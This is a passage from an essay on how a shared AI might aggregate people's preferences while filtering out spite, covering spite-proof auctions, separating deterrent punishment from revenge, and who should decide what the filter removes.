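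The order is unfair to whoever comes last, and the item may go to someone who values it less than a later bidder does. Aradhye and colleagues proved that these defects are unavoidable. A spite-proof auction that treats all bidders alike, or that never gives the item to someone who has been outbid, can never sell anything.

Their proof concerns auctions, so it doesn't show that a spite-proof bargain is impossible. But the Nash solution shares the feature that causes the problem in auctions, which is that Ben's reports about himself affect what Cora gets. Deleting every spiteful term from the formula would not stop him from choosing his reports to hurt her. An AI that could read people's preferences directly would avoid this problem, which is a strong reason not to base such a bargain on questionnaires.

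### Punishment that is worth keeping

A filter that removed every wish to punish would go too far, because people bargaining over a shared AI would have good reasons to want cheating to be unprofitable. Macé and colleagues, who want AI agents to be able to punish cheating, suggest distinguishing punishment from spite by examining the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a thief can gain 10 units and has a 50% chance of being caught. A fine of 20 units makes the theft worthless on average, and a slightly higher fine makes it a loss. If the victim wants a fine of 50, the AI could treat the first 20 or so as deterrence and the rest as revenge. It could keep the deterrent portion even if the victim had never thought about deterrence, because other people benefit from it.

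Real cases are harder because the AI would need to know how often it would catch thieves, and whether a threat of 20 units would deter someone who was angry or desperate. If it could prevent theft altogether, it would hardly need to punish anyone, and almost all of the demand would be revenge. But if the filter removed people's desire for revenge before the AI had made them safe, cheaters might have less to fear than they do now.

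### Who draws the line

Yudkowsky discusses a simple filter that would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He objects that someone has to decide that compassion is good and hatred is bad, and that this judgement is itself a product of a human mind. He would rather have the AI extrapolate everyone's capacity to make such judgements than build in the programmers' own. He applies the same reasoning to a list of inalienable rights, and expects he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten.

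This is a good reason for designers to distrust their own lists, but it doesn't justify having no filter. Leaving spite in the bargain is also a decision, and Cora would suffer from it. Letting everyone vote on the filter wouldn't avoid the problem either, since spiteful people would vote too, and a united majority could classify a minority's ordinary wishes as malice.

Cederborg's rule leaves more of the decision to the people who would be harmed. It has no list of bad emotions, and Steve can approve a preference that the designers would find shocking. The designers still have to define when a preference is about Steve and what counts as concern for him, but disagreements about these definitions are likely to be narrower than disagreements about which feelings are evil.

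The hope on Arbital is that people can agree on a procedure more easily than on its results. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both let an AI settle the question by sound scientific reasoning. Agreement is easier before the AI answers, when neither physicist knows who will lose. A filter that removes spite is harder to agree on this way because people already know a good deal about whom they hate and want to see punished.
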